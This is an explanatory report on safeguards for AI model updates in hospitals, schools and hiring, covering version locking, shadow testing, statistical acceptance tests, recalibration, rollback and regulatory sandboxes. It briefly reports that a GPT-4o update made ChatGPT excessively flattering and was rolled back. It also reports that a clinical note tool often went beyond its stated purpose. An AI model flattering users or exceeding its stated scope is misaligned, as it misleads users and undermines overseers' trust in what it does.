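
The most useful safeguards start before a new version reaches anyone, because later options depend on the old version remaining available. A hospital can wait for an independent evaluation only if it can refuse the update in the meantime, and a school can keep its old marking model until the summer only if the developer still runs it.

### Keeping the tested version

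Version locking means keeping one tested version in use until someone decides to replace it. Chen and colleagues recommend it for tuberculosis software, along with background testing, recalibration and a plan for returning to the old version. They add that nobody has yet validated the whole procedure.

A hospital can lock the version of software that runs on its own computers. If the software runs on the developer's servers, only the developer can lock it, and a product built on a general-purpose model also needs the model's supplier to cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic let developers request dated versions of many models, but both companies eventually retire those versions. Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, a minimum shorter than most school terms.

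A locked version's performance still drifts, and it may need security fixes. The deployer should therefore set a date to review the lock and ask the developer to keep security fixes separate from changes to the model.

### Running the new version in the background

In shadow testing, the new version runs beside the current one on real cases, but its outputs don't affect anyone. The London breast screening study used this method, although it compared Google's system with human readers rather than with an older version. Kelly and colleagues wanted the AI's recall rate to be no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's. At both screening services, the AI's rate was far above this limit at first, so the team raised the AI's threshold.

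| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, new threshold | 6.7% | 10% |
| First reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The new threshold brought service 1 just within the limit but left service 2 more than 5 points above the first reader. If the system had been live from the first day, it would have marked hundreds of extra mammograms for recall, and radiologists would have had to review them.

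Smaller changes would have been much harder to see. Service 1 had only 23 screen-detected cancers in the whole study, or two or three a week. At that rate, some weeks will have no cancers and others six, just by chance. Weekly recall rates vary too, and at a service that screens 400 women a week with a true recall rate of 6.7%, the weekly figure can easily fall anywhere from about 4% to 9%. The mix of women also changed during the study, with more cancers among those screened after the threshold moved.

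Checking particular groups takes even longer. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per group, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. A group that makes up a tenth of the women would take two to three years to reach that many examinations at the study's pace.

Shadow testing can also correct a misleading laboratory result. TORTUS, an AI tool that drafts doctors' notes, had one safeguard to remove invented content and another to stop users from manipulating the tool into doing things outside its purpose. Both worked in a virtual test. In a shadow run on real consultations, the first still worked, but the second had no significant effect because the doctors weren't trying to manipulate the tool. These results are from the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) by the Medicines and Healthcare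 products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK.

The method requires extra computing and someone to compare the results. It can't show how radiologists or teachers would respond to the new outputs, since they don't see them. In hiring, it can show which applicants would drop out of the top 50 but not whether they would have been good employees.

### An acceptance test for updates

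Developers usually try many possible changes and keep the one that scores best, which can mislead them even when everyone is honest. If a developer tries 173 settings and none is better than the current one, some will still score higher by chance, and the best of them will look like an improvement.

Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested a way to reject such updates. Sunaryono defines a false improvement as an update that beats the current version on the data used to choose it but does no better on separate data. When a developer accepted every apparent gain, 12.5% to 25.6% of those updates were false improvements, depending on the collection of datasets. Among apparent gains of half a percentage point or less, at least 38% were false.

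BRIDGE normally works as follows:

1. Train the models on 630 cases with known answers, and set aside another 1,800.
2. Split the 1,800 cases into three groups of 600.
3. Choose the best setting using two of the groups, then compare it with the current version on the third. Repeat this until each group has served once as the test.
4. Combine the 1,800 comparisons. Draw 1,800 of them at random, allowing repeats, and calculate the gain. Do this 20,000 times.
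5. Accept the update only if the fifth percentile of those gains is above 0.005, or half a percentage point.

Step 3 matters because it never tests a setting on cases used to choose it. Steps 4 and 5 reject gains that are too small or too uncertain. If the update passes, the developer chooses the final setting using all 1,800 cases, so the released version can differ slightly from those tested.

These invented results, which use accuracy as the measure, show how the rule treats three updates.

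| Newly right | Newly wrong | Gain in accuracy | Fifth percentile | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1.1 points | About 0.7 | Accept |
| 80 | 60 | 1.1 points | About 0 | Reject |
| 100 | 60 | 2.2 points | About 1.1 | Accept |

The first two updates have the same gain, but the second changes many more results, which makes its gain less certain. BRIDGE is therefore less likely to pass updates that cause many negative flips. But it doesn't limit the number of negative flips, and the third update passes even though 60 people lose a correct result. A hospital that wants to protect those people has to add its own limit.

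#### The clinical results

Sunaryono applied the test to 12 prediction tasks built from existing records, including mammography, intensive care and health surveys. Each task ran 200 times with different random samples, giving 2,400 decisions. The main measure was net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ patients) − ¼ × (false positives ÷ patients)

Finding one more sick patient counts as much as avoiding four false alarms. Accepting every apparent gain produced false improvements 20.0% of the time. BRIDGE accepted 1,199 updates, and none was a false improvement.

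That result is weaker than it looks. All the false improvements under the simple rule came from two US health surveys, which supplied four tasks each. When Sunaryono compared the six sources of data instead of the 12 tasks, the difference could have been chance (p = 0.17). An earlier run on the same tasks, with a different measure, had also failed its planned criterion. With balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to sick and healthy patients, false improvements were rare under either rule (0.3% and 0.4%), so the test added nothing.

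The accepted updates would also have created much more work, raising the number of patients flagged from 98 to 386 per 1,000. About 91 of the extra 288 were sick and 197 were not. This is a clear gain if finding a sick patient is worth four false alarms, and still a gain if it is worth more than about 2.2. But a clinic with room for 150 follow-up appointments per 1,000 patients couldn't use the updates. Part of the gain came from correcting a starting threshold of 0.5 that nobody had chosen for clinical use.

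BRIDGE also rejects some good updates. Across the collections, it accepted 34% to 80% of the worthwhile updates that the simple rule accepted. An easier alternative is to choose the update on one part of the data and test it once on the rest. In the clinical tasks, this method also accepted no false improvements, though it accepted 41 to 46 updates per 100 decisions, compared with 50 for BRIDGE. A hospital without a statistician would lose little by using this method instead.

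BRIDGE is free and takes a fraction of a second once the models have run, but getting the thousands of cases with known answers that it needs is expensive. Sunaryono tested it only on data in tables, so it is unproven for images and language models.

### Separating a better model from an easier test

Patients and equipment change, so developers also need to replace their test cases, which makes scores on the old and new cases hard to compare. If a model scored 0.60 last year and its successor scores 0.80 on this year's cases, the gain may come from a better model or from easier cases.

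FDA researchers propose three measures to tell these apart. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, define the first two as follows:

learning = new version's score on new cases − old version's score on new cases

potential = old version's score on old cases − old version's score on new cases

Learning is the improvement that comes from the model. Potential measures how much harder the new cases are for the old version, and so how much lost performance an update might recover.

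| | Easier cases | Better model | Harder cases, model catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, old cases | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Old version, new cases | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| New version, new cases | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Learning | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Potential | −0.20 | 0 | 0.15 |

In the first column the update achieved nothing, but a developer could advertise a rise from 0.60 to 0.80 by reporting only each version's score on its own test. In the last column the score hasn't moved, but it would have fallen to 0.65 without the update.

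Retention is the new version's average score on earlier sets of cases, with recent sets counting more. If it scores 0.80 on last year's cases and 0.60 on those from the year before, the weights Burgon and colleagues use (about 62% and 38%) give a retention of 0.72. A low figure matters if the hospital still sees patients like the earlier ones.

Burgon and colleagues tested the measures on chest X-rays, simulating a change in the patients over four updates. When they let only the model's last layer change, its learning never reached its potential and its performance slowly fell, while retention stayed fairly steady. The measures correctly showed that the model was failing to adapt rather than forgetting. But the researchers had created the problem themselves, and each test set had only 300 patients, half of them with the disease. They also used AUC, which can't show whether an old threshold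 still works.

Calculating any of this requires the old version and the old cases, which is another reason for a developer not to delete them.

### Limits for each group

An update can pass overall and still fail one group of people. A deployer can reduce this risk by setting limits for each group before seeing the results.

Testing companies have done this for years. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) describes the limits that the US testing company ETS applied to its essay-scoring software. The average machine score had to be within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score overall, and within 0.10 for any group. If marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, the group limit is one point.

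Such limits can reveal problems. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012) found that ETS's software gave essays by test-takers from mainland China noticeably higher scores than human markers did, although its scores matched the markers' well overall.

Checking an AI tool's results for each group is usually difficult because there are too few cases. If machine and human marks correlate at 0.7, a school needs about 230 essays per group, all marked by both the machine and a person, to measure the average gap between the two sets of marks to within 0.10 standard deviations. Improving results for one group can also worsen them for another. The developer of DeepX AI, a skin cancer tool, discussed this risk with MHRA's programme because it wanted to know how to retrain its model on underrepresented skin tones without making it less accurate for other patients.

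### Recalibrating the threshold

Local recalibration means choosing a new threshold from the deployer's own cases. For example, to catch 90% of tuberculosis patients, a clinic can run the new version on X-rays from 100 confirmed patients and pick the score that 90 of them reach. After the Lunit update, this would have prevented most of the extra false referrals that came from keeping the old threshold. But with only 100 patients, the true sensitivity could easily be anywhere from about 82% to 95%.

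The clinic also has to test some people the software cleared. If it sends only high scorers to the laboratory, it never learns how many patients it misses. Chen and colleagues cite a program in the Philippines that raised its threshold from 0.5 to 0.68. The estimated share of laboratory tests saved rose from 24.9% to 41.9%, and the share of patients missed rose from 4.4% to 10.0%. But most people with low scores had never had a laboratory test, so the number missed is uncertain.

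Separate thresholds for different groups may achieve little, even if they sound fairer. In Uganda, thresholds set by age and sex raised sensitivity by only 1.9 percentage points without changing specificity. One product's specificity was 87.3% for people who had never had tuberculosis and 37.3% for those who had. Raising the threshold for the second group would spare many of them a test but would miss some whose disease had returned. Chen and colleagues suggest that comparing these patients' new X-rays with their old ones may be better.

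### Releasing in stages and going back

Once a version has passed its checks, a deployer can use it in one clinic, or on a tenth of cases, before using it everywhere. The Danish screening program similarly allowed single reading for the lowest scores first and for more scores later. The drawback of a staged release in marking and hiring is that people competing for the same grade or job would get results from different versions.

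During the release, the deployer needs performance limits that trigger action when crossed. AUC alone is a poor basis for these limits because it can stay steady while a model's risk estimates become less accurate. *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) simulates a model whose AUC stays near 0.83 for a year while its calibration error rises from 0.02 to 0.12. With an error of that size, patients told they have a 30% risk might really have an 18% risk. The simulation doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Chakraborty suggests increasing human review or suspending the model when a preset limit is crossed.

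Rollback means returning to the previous version. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company's tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt something was off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release.

Rolling back to an earlier version works only if that version still exists and accepts current inputs. It also doesn't undo what happened while the newer version was in use. A school that adopts a new marking model on Monday and returns to the old one on Friday still has to decide what to do about the essays marked in between.

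### Moscow's repeated tests

A public body can run these checks for many hospitals at once. Since 2020, a center belonging to Moscow's health department has tested AI products before and during their use in the city's imaging network. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) describes how one product, Celsus Mammography, went through this testing.

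A product needed an AUC of at least 0.81 on 100 mammograms to enter the network, and none of its accuracy figures could be more than 10% below its developer's claims. Once it was in use, technical faults had to affect fewer than 10% of examinations each month. A radiologist also reviewed 20 random cases each month, and later 80.

| Version | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14.0 | 0.73 | 62% | 84% |
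| 0.15.0 | 0.81 | 68% | 84% |
| 0.16.0 | 0.91 | 84% | 86% |
| 0.17.0 | 0.94 | 92% | 78% |
| 0.18.0 | 0.91 | 85% | 93% |

The first version failed. Its developer had claimed a sensitivity of 72%, but the test found 62%. The next version passed after a month of changes. Over the following two years, the average share of examinations with technical faults fell from 9% to 1%, and in January 2023 the city's compulsory health insurance began paying for the service.

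The program was quick enough to retest each major version, but its test was too small. With 100 cases, an AUC of 0.81 is compatible with a true value from about 0.72 to 0.90, so version 0.15.0 may have passed by luck. The tests also reused the same cases, and the developer received detailed feedback between them, which makes later scores less trustworthy. The last update still passed even though its sensitivity fell from 92% to 85%, meaning it missed about three or four more of the 50 abnormal cases.

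The program didn't require a retest for updates that only corrected coding errors. That saves time, but the Turnitin bug that let the detector score very short essays shows that a coding error can affect people as much as a new model can. Vasilev and colleagues, two of whom worked for the developer, didn't collect figures on cancers found, women recalled or cancers missed. The program therefore shows that a city can test updates regularly, but not that this helped patients.

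### Protecting people during and after an update

#### Storing the version with each result

Moscow requires every AI output to carry the product's name, its version, and the date and time. Recording these details takes little effort and makes most other protections possible. A school or employer would also need to store the threshold, the inputs and the score. Since October 2025, California's employment rules have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

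Deleting data to protect privacy can also remove evidence needed for an appeal. In Illinois, an employer must delete an applicant's video interview within 30 days of receiving the applicant's request, but that recording may be the only evidence of how the software assessed them. Employers should tell applicants this before they request deletion.

#### No updates in the middle of a round

An exam board or employer can also agree not to change versions until everyone competing for the same grade or job has a result. ETS has generally upgraded its essay-scoring engine once a year, which makes this easy, but Turnitin's recent updates all came at times of year when many universities are teaching or examining.

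The rule needs an exception for serious faults. If a fault like this appears halfway through, the fairest response is to pause, fix it and run every case again. Employers that hire continuously can use one version for each month's applications.

#### A route without AI

Some people can't or don't want to use the AI route. In the London study, 43 women opted out. Screening services need a second human reader in any case, because Google's system can't process some mammograms, such as those of women with breast implants.

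New York City's hiring law requires employers to tell candidates how to request an alternative selection process, but it doesn't require them to offer one. A non-AI route also does little for candidates if it takes twice as long or if recruiters treat the request as a bad sign. Maintaining that route takes staff time, and it becomes harder if the organization has cut the jobs of the people who used to do the work.

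#### Looking back after a fault

When someone finds a fault, the deployer can search for everyone it affected instead of waiting for complaints. Massachusetts did this with its 1,400 wrongly scored essays.

In 2020, the online tutoring company iTutorGroup used application software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant discovered this by reapplying with a more recent date of birth and getting an interview. In a 2023 settlement with the EEOC, the company agreed to pay $365,000 to rejected applicants and invite them to apply again, though an invitation three years later was worth much less than an interview in 2020. The software followed a simple age rule, so it was easy to work out whom it had affected. To find the people a machine learning model had wrongly rejected, an employer would have to rerun old applications on a corrected version, which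 it can do only if it kept them.

### Contracts and incident reports

A deployer can write many of these protections into its contract.

| Term | What it gives the deployer | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before each update | Time to test | The developer may not know that its own supplier has changed the model |
| Right to delay an update | A locked version until the end of a term or hiring round | The supplier retires the old model |
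| Access to old versions | Evidence for appeals | Running them costs money |
| Test results for each version | A basis for comparison | The developer chooses the tests |
| Right to leave without penalty | Bargaining power | Switching products takes months |

Contracts often define updates too narrowly. The EU's model clauses for public bodies that buy AI require suppliers to revise their technical documentation after every substantial modification. The AI Act's definition of that term excludes retraining that the developer planned from the start. A school would do better to ask for notice of any change that can alter an output.

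Incident reports can reveal faults that no single deployer would recognize. In the UK, doctors and patients can report problems with medical devices to MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme. But MHRA notes that surveillance rules are designed for problems that appear as distinct events, while an AI system may get worse gradually. A radiologist who sees one missed cancer has no particular reason to suspect an update. MHRA's report recommends considering how to strengthen incident reporting for AI devices.

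Schools and employers have no equivalent scheme. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, which a nonprofit runs, but nobody has to investigate the case. A university consortium or an employers' association could collect reports by product and version, which might show within days that the same update had caused problems at 20 universities or employers.

### The UK's supervised trials

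MHRA's AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox, a program in which developers test products and ideas under a regulator's supervision. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026. MHRA chose seven of the 51 applicants, and four of the seven took part only in simulations.

The most relevant result for updates came from Safe Summarisation, NHS England's tool for drafting hospital discharge summaries. Its team planned for changes to the tool's instructions and underlying language model. The team tracks measures such as how often the tool invents facts in daily use. It applies the same measures to each new version and can't release one that fails to meet any of the limits. The MHRA concluded that an AI judge wasn't enough on its own to check the summaries and that clinicians had to calibrate the measures.

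Without active safeguards, about 39% of TORTUS's real notes showed signs of going beyond the tool's stated purpose, for example by helping with a clinical decision instead of recording one. With safeguards, the figure was 20%. One of the safeguards had no significant effect in real use, so the drop is hard to explain unless another one produced it. Even at 20%, a developer couldn't assume that the tool was doing only what its label described.

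The Airlock has important limits as an outside check. The developers carried out all the tests and analysis themselves, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*. An independent evaluation found participants were very satisfied but wanted clearer guidance from the program. The evaluation assessed how well the program ran but not whether it made patients safer. Technical experts thought six to 12 months of testing would be more suitable than the six-month engagement.

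MHRA's AI Airlock sandbox is also small, with £1.2 million a year in government funding from 2026 to 2029, according to Pharmafile's *MHRA expands its pioneering AI Airlock programme with £3.6m funding boost* (2026). If MHRA again took seven products a year, that would be about £170,000 each, not counting the developers' own costs. A sandbox can't test every update at that price, but it can work out methods that other developers copy.

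The program is already influencing policy. In October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare that had drawn on the Airlock's work, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). The same source reports that MHRA opened applications that month for a third phase, on monitoring devices after release. In November MHRA announced a separate sandbox for digital mental health technologies in *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026).

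Schools and employers have little like this. Jisc's trial of AI marking came closest, but Jisc is a service provider with no power to keep a product off the market. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes, which could also accept products for education and hiring.

### What a small school or firm can do

A small school can't run BRIDGE or measure results for every group, but it can catch a large change. A teacher could mark 50 essays once and run them through the marking tool at the start of each term and after every announced update. That would easily reveal a shift as large as the one between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, but not a small bias against students who speak English as a second language.

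An employer with 600 applicants could have a recruiter read 30 random applications from the 550 that the software ranked too low to advance, without seeing their scores. If several are strong, the ranking isn't working. Even if none of the 30 is strong, up to about 50 of the 550 could still be.

Both could record the version number if the product shows one, avoid switching versions during a round, and let people ask for a human decision. These steps take some staff time but no technical skill. If the developer won't identify the version or announce updates, a small buyer's best protection is to choose another product or avoid using the tool for important decisions.

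Larger tests are better shared among deployers. Moscow's center tested Celsus for 112 medical facilities, and a school district or group of small firms could pay one team to test each version. Each deployer would still have to check its own threshold, because a shared test can't represent everyone's students, patients or applicants.

### Whether developers can check themselves

Developers have to do most of the testing, because no public body could examine every release in advance. They can run a new version within hours, and they often still have the old ones. Many also have a commercial reason to be careful, since a bad update can lose them customers.

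A developer that sets and marks its own test can keep testing updates until one passes. Suppose a worthless update has a 2% chance of passing. If the developer tests 20 of them independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 33%. An outsider who sees only the successful result can't tell how many attempts came before it. Requiring developers to register each test before running it would help, but someone other than the developer would have to keep the register.

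Moscow's first test of Celsus also shows why outside measurement matters. The product's sensitivity on someone else's cases was lower than its developer had claimed. In later rounds, most of the developer's claims proved too low, so a buyer couldn't have known from the claims alone which ones to trust.

Outside checks don't have to delay every release. An independent body could keep a secret set of test cases, run a random sample of new versions on them, and inspect the records of the other versions. In medicine, an agency could use images with confirmed diagnoses. For essays, an exam board could use scripts that several examiners have marked. For hiring, nobody has a comparable set of right answers, so an outside body could check for consistency and unequal treatment but not whether the software picks good workers.
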